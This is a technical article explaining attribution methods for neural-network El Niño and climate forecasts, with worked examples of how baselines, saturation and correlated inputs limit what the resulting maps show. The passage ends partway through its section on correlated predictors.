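# Explaining deep-learning forecasts of the ocean and climate: attribution methods and their limits

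## Forecasting models and what it means to explain them

Neural networks now forecast the weather, El Niño, marine heatwaves and sea ice, and some of them match models built from the equations of physics. A neural network is a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs fit past data. Nobody can tell just by reading those numbers which ocean or atmospheric conditions a given forecast depends on. Climate scientists therefore use explanation methods, which compute how much each input mattered. Researchers call these methods post-hoc because they analyze a trained network without changing it.

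Scientists use explanations of a forecast to decide whether to trust it, and sometimes to look for precursors that nobody has noticed. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) points out that both uses are difficult because there is rarely a correct explanation to check against.

### El Niño and the water beneath it

El Niño is a warming of the central and eastern equatorial Pacific. It returns every two to seven years, usually starting between April and June and peaking between October and February, according to the *September 2026 Quick Look* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI). La Niña is its cold counterpart, and the whole cycle is called the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO). The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) describes a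 very strong El Niño as firmly established.

Forecasters track the cycle with the Niño 3.4 index, the average sea surface temperature anomaly between 5°S and 5°N and between 170°W and 120°W. An anomaly is a departure from normal for the time of year. The index was +2.5°C in the US Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* of 12 November 2026.

In normal years the trade winds push warm surface water toward Indonesia, so the warm layer is thick in the west and thin in the east. The thermocline, the zone under that layer where temperature falls steeply with depth, slopes upward from west to east. Near South America it is so shallow that cold water wells up and cools the surface. The contrast between the warm west and cool east helps drive the trade winds.

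That loop also amplifies disturbances. If the winds slacken, warm water spreads east and the eastern thermocline sinks, so the upwelling water is less cold and the eastern surface warms. This reduces the east-west temperature contrast, which slackens the winds further. Oceanographers call this the Bjerknes feedback. All its elements were present in the 2026 event by September, when IRI reported weakened trade-wind circulation, westerly wind anomalies and water more than 8°C warmer than normal at depths of roughly 50 to 150 metres in the central and eastern Pacific.

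The feedback explains how an event grows but gives little help in predicting one a year ahead. For that, scientists look at the volume of warm water along the equator, which changes slowly. In the recharge oscillator theory, wind anomalies build up this volume and later discharge it, changing the depth of the thermocline and tipping the Pacific toward El Niño or La Niña. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026) uses this theory as its physical benchmark. Consistent with the theory, the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026) reports that heat content in the top 300 metres across the equatorial Pacific is greatest before and early in an El Niño, and least before and early in a La Niña. The heat for an El Niño can therefore already be present below the surface while the surface still looks ordinary.

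El Niño forecasts that start in the northern spring are less reliable than those that start at other times of year, a problem known as the spring predictability barrier. CLIVAR, an international research programme on the ocean and climate, gives the example of 2014. That spring, most operational systems predicted a "super El Niño" by the end of the year, but growth stalled after the summer and only a moderate warm event followed. The usual explanation is that wind and sea surface temperature influence each other only weakly in spring, so chance bursts of wind can change how the event develops.

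### A network that predicts one number

The running example is the network that Ham, Kim and Luo introduced in *Deep learning for multi-year ENSO forecasts* (2019). It is old for the field, but researchers still analyze it, most recently Gan, Chen and colleagues in *Explore the Ideology of Deep Learning in ENSO Forecasts* (2026).

The model takes six maps as input, three of sea surface temperature anomalies and three of heat content anomalies (the average temperature of the upper 300 metres), covering the same three consecutive months. Each map covers the globe from 55°S to 60°N on a grid of 72 by 24 points, so the six maps contain 10,368 numbers. The model predicts the Niño 3.4 index, averaged over three months, at a lead time of 1 to 23 months.

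The network is convolutional. Small filters slide across the maps and give a high value wherever the local pattern resembles the filter. After each of the first two rounds of filtering, the network keeps only the largest value in every two-by-two block, which shrinks the maps to 36 by 12 and then 18 by 6. A final layer combines the remaining values into the forecast. With this design, a warm patch somewhat east of its usual place can still count toward the prediction.

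The main obstacle was a shortage of data, because global ocean temperature records begin in 1871 and provide fewer than 150 examples for each calendar month. Ham and colleagues first trained the network on climate model simulations, which contain many El Niños, and then continued training on a reanalysis for 1871 to 1973. They tested it on 1984 to 2017, leaving a ten-year gap so that slowly changing ocean conditions from the training period would not affect the results. The correlation between the predicted and observed index stayed above 0.5 for leads of up to 17 months. SINTEX-F, a leading physics-based system, had a correlation of 0.37 at 17 months.

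Later networks have expanded their inputs more than their forecast range. The model in *Towards Long-Range ENSO Prediction with an Explainable Deep Learning Model* (2025) uses twelve months of data on nine fields, including salinity, currents and wind stress, to predict the next 24 months of the index. *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (2025) reports skill out to 20 months for a 2023 network. The network in *Long-term prediction of ENSO with physics-guided Deep Echo State Networks* (2026) also keeps its correlation above 0.5 for up to 20 months and trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. But the spring barrier remains, now as a sharp drop in performance around June and July.

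### Models that forecast whole fields

Weather networks, by contrast, predict a complete map of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then use it as the input for the next prediction, repeating this until the forecast reaches two weeks. The Met Office scientist Doug McNeall describes this procedure, called an autoregressive rollout, in *Experts* (Tandon, 2026), a set of interviews for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Small errors in one step enter the next, so long rollouts can drift. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) lengthened the step from 6 to 24 hours in its new six-week model, partly to limit this build-up of errors, and the model now reaches week six in about 40 steps. Explaining the final map requires tracing influence back through all of these steps.

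Some El Niño forecasts include both maps and an index. The network in *Convolutional GRU Network for Seasonal Prediction of the El Niño-Southern Oscillation* (2023) predicts a sequence of sea surface temperature maps, and its developers calculate the Niño 3.4 index from them.

By late 2026 whole-field networks are routine in weather forecasting. ECMWF runs an operational AI ensemble (a set of parallel forecasts) alongside its physics-based system. It started running the six-week model in experimental real-time mode in December and has publicly released that model's weights. ECMWF's *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026) describes a pilot that lets public institutions run AI forecasts on desktop-like machines. Climate modelling is further behind. In *AI and climate modeling update* (2026), the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt writes that emulators (networks trained to imitate a physics-based model or a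 reanalysis) do well on longer time scales only in limited situations, and that none is yet a real climate model.

### Choosing what to explain

Most explanation methods need a single number to explain, and the El Niño network already outputs one. A network that produced a full map on the same 72-by-24 grid would have 1,728 outputs, each depending on 10,368 inputs, which gives about 18 million sensitivities for one forecast. To explain such a map, researchers first have to choose one quantity to calculate sensitivities for. It can be the temperature at one grid point, an average over a box, or any other quantity that varies smoothly with the output. Meteorologists studying tropical cyclones have used the kinetic energy of the wind inside a chosen region.

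The choice of forecast quantity affects the explanation. If the western half of a box warms while the eastern half cools, the box average barely changes, and an explanation of that average may miss the causes of both changes. Higgs and colleagues found in their tests that combining outputs into one number before computing sensitivities can hide finer structure, although doing so separately for every output quickly requires too much computation.

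Explanations also differ in how many forecasts they cover. A local explanation covers one forecast, such as the prediction for the winter of 1997/98 made from ocean maps of mid-1996. A global explanation describes the network's behaviour over many inputs. Higgs and colleagues suggest that a farmer deciding when to plant may want a local explanation, while a government setting water policy may want a global one.

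The simplest way to make a global map is to average local ones, but an input that raises the forecast in half the cases and lowers it in the other half can then average to zero. Taking absolute values first avoids this cancellation but discards the sign, so the map no longer distinguishes warming influences from cooling ones. For El Niño, a global map that pools every starting month can also blur the differences between spring forecasts and the rest.

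### Sensitivity, attribution and the adjoint

Suppose the forecast Niño 3.4 index rises by 0.3°C for every extra degree of heat content in a patch of the western Pacific. The forecast's *sensitivity* to that patch is 0.3. If the patch is 2°C warmer than normal, its *attribution* is 0.6°C, which is the amount it contributes to the difference between this forecast and the forecast for a normal ocean. If the patch is at its normal temperature, its attribution is zero, but the sensitivity is still 0.3.

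So a map of sensitivities and a map of attributions can look quite different and both be correct. An attribution also depends on the reference state, or baseline. The same patch would get a different share if the baseline were last year's ocean instead of a normal one. Real networks are not linear, so the figure of 0.3 would change with the state of the ocean. The methods differ mainly in how they deal with that.

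Weather scientists were computing the sensitivities of forecasts long before they used neural networks. They derive a tangent-linear model from a physics-based model to calculate how a small change in the starting conditions would change every part of the forecast. Finding which starting conditions most affect one forecast number this way would take a separate run for each input, or 10,368 runs on the El Niño network's grid. An adjoint model runs backward from that number and gives its sensitivity to every starting condition in a single run. Forecasters have used adjoints to trace the sources of forecast errors and to decide where extra observations would help most. Both models are valid only for small changes around a particular state.

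The gradient of a neural network is mathematically the same as an adjoint sensitivity. Neural-network software computes it automatically by applying the chain rule backward through every operation, whereas developing and maintaining an adjoint for a traditional weather model takes years of work. The adjoint of a physics-based model gives the response of a set of physical equations, while the gradient of a network gives the response of the function it learned in training. The adjoint is therefore useful as an independent physical reference for the network's behaviour, though an approximate one, because the equations in a real weather model are themselves approximations. Such references may become easier to obtain, as Schmidt reports that Koldunov and colleagues used AI agents in 2026 to translate a full ocean model into a programming framework with built-in automatic differentiation.

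### Three questions that need separate answers

A map might show that an El Niño forecast depends strongly on heat content in the western Pacific. A reader could draw three conclusions from it, each of which needs its own evidence: that the network uses that heat, that the network's response matches the physics of the ocean, and that extra heat there would help to bring on an El Niño.

An attribution map is faithful if it correctly shows how the network used its inputs, whether or not the network's reasoning matches how the ocean works. A map that looks right to an oceanographer is weak evidence of faithfulness because, as Higgs and colleagues warn, an explanation can agree with a scientist's prior understanding and still misstate how the model reached its prediction. A more direct check is to alter the inputs that the map marks as important and see whether the forecast changes, although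 careless alterations produce ocean states that could never occur.

Checking whether the network's behaviour matches the physics requires comparing it with something outside the network, such as an adjoint or an established theory like the recharge oscillator. Good forecasts are not enough, because where small errors grow slowly, a network can respond to its inputs in many wrong ways and still produce a nearly correct forecast.

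A causal claim concerns what would happen if the ocean were different. The historical record shows which conditions came before El Niños, but conditions that tend to occur together can be used interchangeably by a network. Evidence of causation comes from intervening. Researchers cannot do this to the Pacific itself, so in practice they change the state of a physics-based simulation and let it run, as Hui and colleagues did with a simplified model of the tropical Pacific.

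A case that Schmidt describes shows how an explanation can be faithful to a network whose behaviour is physically wrong. Weather tends to persist, so a network trained on past weather learns that the next state will resemble the present one. If the whole sea surface is suddenly warmed, a physics-based model warms the air above it, while the network's forecast stays close to the air temperatures it started from. If a sensitivity map for this network's forecast of tomorrow's air temperature over the Pacific showed a strong dependence on today's air temperature and almost none on the sea, it would accurately reveal that the network responds too little to the ocean. The strong link between today's air and tomorrow's could not be read as purely causal, since the air is warm on both days largely because of the same warm water beneath it. In ordinary weather the forecasts would still score well,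 because the sea surface seldom changes much from one day to the next.

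## How attribution methods compute an explanation

The formulas use f for the trained network, x for its input and f(x) for the output number. For the El Niño network, x is its 10,368 input values and f(x) is the predicted index. Most methods return one value for each input value, and researchers plot the results as a map.

Higgs and colleagues sort the main methods into three families. Sensitivity methods compute how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Implicit-baseline attribution divides the output among the inputs using a reference built into the formula, usually an input of all zeros. Explicit-baseline attribution does the same with a reference the user chooses.

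Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* that sensitivities and attributions have different units. A sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input, so comparing the sensitivities to temperature and salinity requires first putting both inputs on a common scale. Attributions are all in the units of the output, here degrees of the Niño 3.4 index.

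We can compare the methods on a simple function, f = x₁·x₂², at the point (1, 1) with the baseline at (0, 0). The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the point, so the attributions to the two inputs must sum to 1 if they account for the whole change.

### Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad

The simplest method is the gradient:

saliency of input i = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x

For the example function, the two derivatives are x₂² and 2x₁x₂, so the gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 2). A small increase in x₂ therefore raises the output about twice as much as the same increase in x₁. The gradient is accurate only for small changes. If x₂ rises by 0.1, the gradient predicts an output of 1.2 and the true value is 1.21, but if x₂ rises by 1, the gradient predicts 3 and the true value is 4.

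A positive saliency means that increasing the input would raise the output, whatever the input's current value. On a heat content map, a patch can be colder than normal and still have positive saliency, because extra heat there would raise the predicted index. Many published maps show absolute values of saliency, which give only the strength of the response.

Gradient maps often look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the derivatives of a network fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They moved a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see. The network still classified it correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input, compute the gradient, and average over n noisy copies:

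SmoothGrad of input i = (1/n) × Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x + noise

On photographs, noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 noisy copies changed the maps little. With 50 copies, SmoothGrad takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. The example function is already smooth, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes its gradient only from (1, 2) to (1.01, 2).

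Smilkov and colleagues had no correct answer to compare their maps with, so they judged them by eye. Their results show that the maps are easier to read, but not that they are more faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, shows that the averaged gradient is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the network. This no longer holds if the software takes absolute values before averaging, as some versions do.

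### Input times gradient

A gradient becomes an attribution when it is multiplied by the input:

attribution of input i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear forecast, multiplying each input by its gradient gives exactly that input's contribution. For the nonlinear function x₁·x₂² at (1, 1), the method gives (1, 2), which sums to 3, although the output rises by only 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The sum is too large because the function is flat near (0, 0) and steepens toward (1, 1), but the method applies the steep final gradient to the whole distance.

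A positive value here means that the input's present value pushes the output above what a zero input would give. What zero means depends on how the data were prepared. If the inputs are anomalies, zero represents normal ocean conditions for the time of year, which is a sensible reference. If they are raw temperatures in degrees Celsius, zero represents an ocean at 0°C everywhere. Any input equal to zero gets no attribution, a property Mamalakis and colleagues call "ignorant to zero input".

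### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output number and passes it backward through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the inputs. The amount that each neuron holds is its relevance. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer below, and in the basic version it passes its relevance down in proportion to the terms of that sum:

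Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) × Rₖ

Here Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k in the upper layer, and zⱼₖ is the value of neuron j in the lower layer times the weight connecting it to k. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from the effect of the neurons' constant terms (biases).

The variants differ in how they treat terms of opposite sign. Suppose a neuron receives the values 2 and 1 through weights of +1 and −1. The two terms are +2 and −1, so the neuron's value is 1, and it has a relevance of 1 to pass down.

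| Rule | Passed to the +2 term | Passed to the −1 term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (z) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 0.1 | 1.82 | −0.91 | 0.91 |
| Gamma, with γ = 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, which matters when the terms almost cancel. With terms of +2 and −1.99, the basic rule would pass down 200 and −199 times the neuron's relevance. An epsilon of 0.1 cuts those factors to about 18 and −18. The epsilon rule also loses a little relevance at each layer.

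The alpha-1-beta-0 rule ignores negative terms and divides all the relevance among the positive ones. Every share is then a positive fraction, so the whole map takes the sign of the output, as Mamalakis and colleagues explain. For a forecast of +2°C, the map would be positive or zero everywhere, including at places that lowered the forecast. For −2°C, it would be negative or zero everywhere. The rule suits image classification, where people want to see the evidence for a label, but is less suited to forecasts of a quantity, because scientists often want to know the balance between warming and cooling influences.

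The gamma rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before distributing the relevance. It matches the basic rule when γ is zero, and in most networks it approaches alpha-1-beta-0 as γ grows.

Researchers often mix LRP rules within one network, so a paper that reports only "LRP" has not specified its method. They commonly use the basic rule in the final, fully connected layers and alpha-1-beta-0 in the convolutional ones. Some also use a flat rule in the lowest layers. This rule spreads relevance evenly over all connected inputs and produces a coarser map.

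LRP takes about as much computation as one gradient, and in one common case it reduces to input times gradient. According to Sarpong and Commey, this happens when LRP applies the epsilon rule in every layer of a network that has no biases and uses ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero).

LRP passes relevance through a network's layers, so it cannot be applied to x₁·x₂² as a bare formula. Its attributions can also depend on how the layers are arranged. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, constructed two small networks that give the same output for every input but different attributions under LRP. Networks that make identical forecasts can therefore have different LRP maps, although Sarpong and Commey count the standard rules as consistent in certain types of network.

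### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients for functions that level off. Their example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises with x until x = 1 and is flat afterward. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both saliency and input times gradient are zero, even though the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. An El Niño forecast could level off in the same way if the ocean already held so much heat that a little more would not change the forecast.

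The method averages gradients along the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′)

In practice, the software computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the straight line from x′ to x, averages the results, and multiplies each input's average by the change in that input. In the example that levels off, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. The input changed by 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output.

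For x₁·x₂² the path runs through the points (α, α), where the gradient is (α², 2α²). Averaging the gradient over α from 0 to 1 gives (1/3, 2/3), which sums to 1. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), because each small step along the path changes the output by the sum of every gradient times its input's movement, and these changes add up to the full difference. This property is called completeness, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that it gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. A value of +0.2 at a grid point means that the point accounts for 0.2°C of the difference between this forecast and the baseline forecast.

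Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. Their formula takes the gradient at the end of each step. For x₁·x₂², the resulting attributions sum to about 1.08 with 20 steps and 1.03 with 50. A single step gives (1, 2), the same as input times gradient.

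The straight line is only one possible path, and other paths can give different attributions. If x₁ moves from 0 to 1 first, the output stays at zero until x₂ moves, so x₂ gets all the credit and the attribution is (0, 1). Moving x₂ first gives (1, 0). Both attributions are complete. The argument for the straight line is that it is the only single-path method that always gives equal credit to two inputs with identical roles and values.

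### Shapley values and their approximations

Another way to treat inputs fairly is to try every order and average the results. For x₁·x₂² the two orders gave (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the average is (1/2, 1/2). These are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. With d inputs the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

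The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. The value v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is how much the output changes when input i is added. The first bracket is the probability that the inputs before i in a random ordering are exactly those in S.

Like Integrated Gradients attributions, Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, and a positive value means that the input raised the output relative to the baseline. The two methods can divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because the smaller value determines the output, while Shapley values give each input 1/2, because neither can raise the output alone. If an El Niño needed both subsurface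 heat and favourable winds, a scientist could reasonably want either answer. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference "somewhat subjective".

Computing Shapley values exactly requires the network's output for every possible set of inputs. The El Niño network has 2 to the power of 10,368 such sets, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Even adding the inputs in one random order takes about 10,000 runs of the network. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP for Shapley values applied to model predictions, along with several ways to approximate them.

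*Kernel SHAP* keeps a random selection of inputs at their real values, replaces the others with baseline values, and runs the network. After many such runs, it fits a linear regression to the outputs, with one coefficient for each input. In the regression, a run that keeps s of the d inputs has weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s inputs from d. With four inputs, sets of one or three get a weight of 0.25 and sets of two get 0.125, so the nearly empty and nearly full sets count most. If the regression covers every set, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any model, but it is slow for maps unless the user first groups grid points into regions.

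*Deep SHAP* approximates the Shapley values of small components of the network by comparing each component's value for the actual input with its value for the baseline input. It then combines these Shapley values in a backward pass. This is much faster than computing Shapley values for the whole network directly, but the result is generally only approximate when the network is nonlinear.

*Gradient SHAP*, which Hui and colleagues use in their El Niño study, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data. Its name is somewhat misleading because its results can differ from Shapley values. With the single baseline (0, 0), it gives (1/3, 2/3) for x₁·x₂², the same as Integrated Gradients, and more computation would not bring it closer to the Shapley values of (1/2, 1/2).

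All three approximations require a definition of an "unknown" input. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the network's average output given the known values. Computing this average requires knowing how the remaining inputs depend on the known ones. To make the calculation practical, they assume that all inputs are independent, but neighbouring points in an ocean are not.

### Occlusion and permutation

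Occlusion replaces part of the input and records how the output changes:

attribution of patch p = f(x) − f(x with patch p replaced)

A positive value means the original patch made the output higher than the replacement did. Higgs and colleagues list occlusion outside their three families, but its replacement value, such as normal temperatures for the season, is an explicit baseline. Occlusion needs no gradients and takes one run of the network per patch. If the El Niño network's grid is divided into squares of 6 by 6 points and each square is replaced in all six maps at once, the 48 patches take 48 runs, plus one for the original forecast.

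Setting either input of x₁·x₂² to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives (1, 1). These attributions sum to 2, twice the output, because each input gets full credit for a result that depends on both. Occlusion is in effect a Shapley calculation that uses only the case where the input is added last.

The table lists the results for the example function. A "gradient" in the last column is one forward and one backward pass through the network.

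| Method | Family | Result for x₁·x₂² at (1, 1) | Sum | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Sensitivity | (1, 2) | Not an attribution | 1 gradient |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.1 | Sensitivity | (1.01, 2) | Not an attribution | About 50 gradients |
| Input times gradient | Implicit baseline | (1, 2) | 3 | 1 gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | Explicit baseline | (1/3, 2/3) | 1 | 20 to 300 gradients |
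| Exact Shapley values | Explicit baseline | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 2ᵈ runs for d inputs |
| Occlusion | Explicit baseline, in effect | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 run per patch |

Permutation importance measures how much the network's accuracy depends on an input. The user takes a set of past forecasts, shuffles one input among them so that the 1997 forecast might receive the 1985 value, and measures how much the forecast error grows. The result is global, and computing it requires the observed outcomes as well as the forecasts. The score does not show whether the input raises or lowers the prediction. An input can strongly affect forecasts and still score near zero if its effect does not make them more accurate.

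### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method for convolutional networks that works on the last convolutional layer and not on the input. That layer holds a stack of small maps, each recording where one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the output with respect to every position in every map, averages it over each map to get a weight, and adds up the weighted maps:

wₖ = average over all positions of ∂f/∂Aₖ

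Grad-CAM map = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ )

Here Aₖ is the k-th feature map in the layer. The method takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass. The final ReLU removes negative values, so the resulting map shows only places that push the output up. A researcher explaining a La Niña forecast, where the predicted index is negative, would have to apply the method to −f. The map's values do not add up to the forecast or to its difference from any baseline.

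Grad-CAM's map is also coarse. In the El Niño network, pooling leaves the last convolutional layer with a grid of 18 by 6 cells, so each cell spans 20 degrees of longitude and the Niño 3.4 region is only two and a half cells wide. The network has combined temperature and heat content by that layer, so Grad-CAM cannot separate them. Grad-CAM also averages the gradient over each feature map, which can misrepresent what the network used. A later variant, HiResCAM, omits that step.

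### Contributions are not directions

Hui and colleagues use a simple function to show how sensitivity and attribution can appear to contradict each other. The function is f = x₁ − x₂, evaluated at (1, −1) with a baseline of (0, 0). Its output is 2 and its gradient is (1, −1). Here, Integrated Gradients multiplies each input's change from the baseline by its gradient, which gives 1 × 1 = 1 for the first input and (−1) × (−1) = 1 for the second, even though the second input's gradient is negative.

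If we treat (1, 1) as an instruction and increase both inputs by the same amount, the output does not change, because the increases cancel.

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are temperature anomalies in two patches of ocean, and that the forecast rises when the first patch warms and when the second cools. The first patch is 1°C above normal and the second is 1°C below. Integrated Gradients correctly attributes a contribution of +1 to each patch. The gradient correctly shows that raising the forecast further would take more warming in the first patch and more cooling in the second. The attribution (1, 1) is a list of contributions to the forecast, not a pattern of temperature changes to add to the ocean.

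So a positive value on an attribution map does not mean that warming that place would raise the forecast. A cold patch can have a positive attribution because its cold raises the forecast. Readers need the anomaly map as well to tell this case from a warm patch whose warmth raises the forecast. In a linear forecast, dividing the attribution by the anomaly gives the sensitivity, which for the second patch is 1 / (−1) = −1.

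For a physical system, Hui and colleagues also require that the part of the anomaly lying along the explanation reproduce the forecast by itself. The gradient direction meets this requirement here because the whole anomaly (1, −1) lies along it. The direction (1, 1) fails because it is at right angles to the anomaly, so none of the anomaly lies along it. Their method, based on the average gradient outer product, is designed to meet this stricter standard.

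### Combining maps over events

When researchers average the maps of many El Niño forecasts, signed attributions can cancel even if the network responds in the same way every time. Suppose the forecast's sensitivity to a patch is always 0.3, and the patch is 2°C warmer than average in one year and 2°C colder than average in another. The attributions are +0.6 and −0.6, which average to zero, although the average sensitivity is still 0.3. In any linear forecast with the mean state as its baseline, every input's attributions average to zero over the period used to calculate the mean, however important the input is.

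One solution is to average El Niño and La Niña events separately. A patch that is usually warm before El Niño and raises the forecast is then positive in the El Niño average and negative in the La Niña average. Signed averages also stay complete, meaning that the values on the average map add up to the average difference between the forecasts and the baseline forecast.

Taking absolute values prevents cancellation but breaks completeness. For f = x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), the contributions are +1 and −1 and the output is 0. The absolute values are 1 and 1, as they were at (1, −1), where the output was 2. A map of absolute values therefore cannot distinguish a neutral forecast in which two strong influences cancel from an extreme forecast in which they reinforce each other. In the comparison by Higgs and colleagues, the three families of methods differed more clearly in the direction of influence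 than in its size.

The order of the steps matters too. In the example with +0.6 and −0.6, taking absolute values before averaging gives 0.6, while taking them afterward gives 0. Scaling maps before averaging them also changes the result. Mamalakis and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute value, which makes it easier to compare patterns between methods, but averaging maps scaled this way gives a weak El Niño as much weight as a record one.

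When a network has several outputs, their explanations must also be combined. Higgs and colleagues computed a separate explanation for each output and added the absolute values. In their three-variable test system, one variable ranked as the most important input overall. The separate explanations showed that its importance came largely from its effect on a single output.

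## Limits that follow from the mathematics

Some weaknesses of attribution methods follow from their formulas, and a short calculation can show each one. These weaknesses occur even when the code is correct and the network forecasts well.

### The choice of baseline

An attribution divides up the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its output for a baseline input, so it changes when the baseline changes. For example, a linear forecast of global temperature might give a weight of 0.01 to both a tropical grid point at 28°C and a Siberian one at 2°C. Against a baseline of 0°C everywhere, the tropical point contributes 0.28°C and the Siberian point 0.02°C. Against a past climate in which the two points were at 27°C and −1°C, they contribute 0.01°C and 0.03°C. Changing the baseline reduces the tropical contribution from fourteen times the Siberian one to a third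 of it, without changing the forecast.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2023), in *Carefully Choose the Baseline*, showed the effect in a trained network. They used 80 climate simulations with the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences but different weather and El Niños. The network receives one simulation's map of annual mean temperature, with 10,512 grid points, and predicts the global mean averaged over all 80, so it has to separate the warming common to all of them from chance variations. They trained it on 70 simulations, and its average error on the other ten was 0.068°C.

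They then explained a single prediction, 15.4°C for the year 2022 in one simulation, with four baselines.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Total to divide | Question | Main contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Why is the prediction not 0°C? | Most of the zone from 55°S to 55°N, part of Antarctica |
| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Why is 2022 warmer than 1850–1880? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
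| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Why is 2022 cooler than 2025? | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Why is 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

In the attribution maps, the Himalayas stand out with the 1850–1880 baseline but not with a baseline of zero, while much of the deep tropics stands out only with the zero baseline. Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline, probably because the task is close to linear. A network with twelve hidden layers instead of two gave very similar results. A study comparing Integrated Gradients from a climatological baseline with layer-wise relevance propagation, which normally has a built-in baseline of zero, could therefore find a large disagreement caused entirely by the baselines. Mamalakis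 and colleagues noted that geoscience papers of the time typically did not discuss the baseline.

An input can differ greatly from the baseline and still receive a small attribution. The simulated 2025 used as a baseline had a strong El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, but the attribution map did not highlight that region, which suggests that the network had learned to treat the cycle as noise. High latitudes also contributed little, although they warm a great deal. The researchers speculate that the network relied on steadier regions because natural variability at high latitudes is so large.

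### Saturation

The baseline matters even more when an output levels off. The function tanh(5x) climbs steeply from 0 and flattens just below 1. At x = 1 its gradient is

5 × (1 − tanh²(5)) ≈ 0.0009

Input times gradient gives the same 0.0009, and SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 gives about 0.0015. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of 0 gives tanh(5) − tanh(0) = 0.9999. Someone who saw only the gradient would conclude that x hardly matters, although the output depends only on x. Some units in a real El Niño network saturate this way.

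Halving x to 0.5 would lower the output only to 0.987, because nine-tenths of the rise happens before x reaches 0.3. The attribution of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the output changes in proportion to x. With a baseline of 0.5, the attribution would be 0.013.

Steep functions also need more steps along the path. Integrated Gradients gives 0.875 here when it uses 20 steps and takes the gradient at the end of each, because the coarse steps miss much of the steep part near zero.

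### Correlated predictors

Suppose that two inputs are equal in every training example and that the quantity to predict is x₁. Every function of the form

f = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

then forecasts perfectly, whatever the value of a. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are a·x₁ and (1 − a)·x₂. If both inputs equal 2, the forecast is 2 and the attributions can be (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) or, with a = 3, (6, −4). Each pair is a faithful description of a different network, and no test of skill on similar data can tell the networks apart.

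Details of the training determine which network a researcher gets. Since the two inputs are identical, plain gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between the random starting weights stays the same. Starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 end up as 0.7 and 0.3. If the starting weights are swapped, so are the final ones. A penalty on large weights pulls both toward 0.5.

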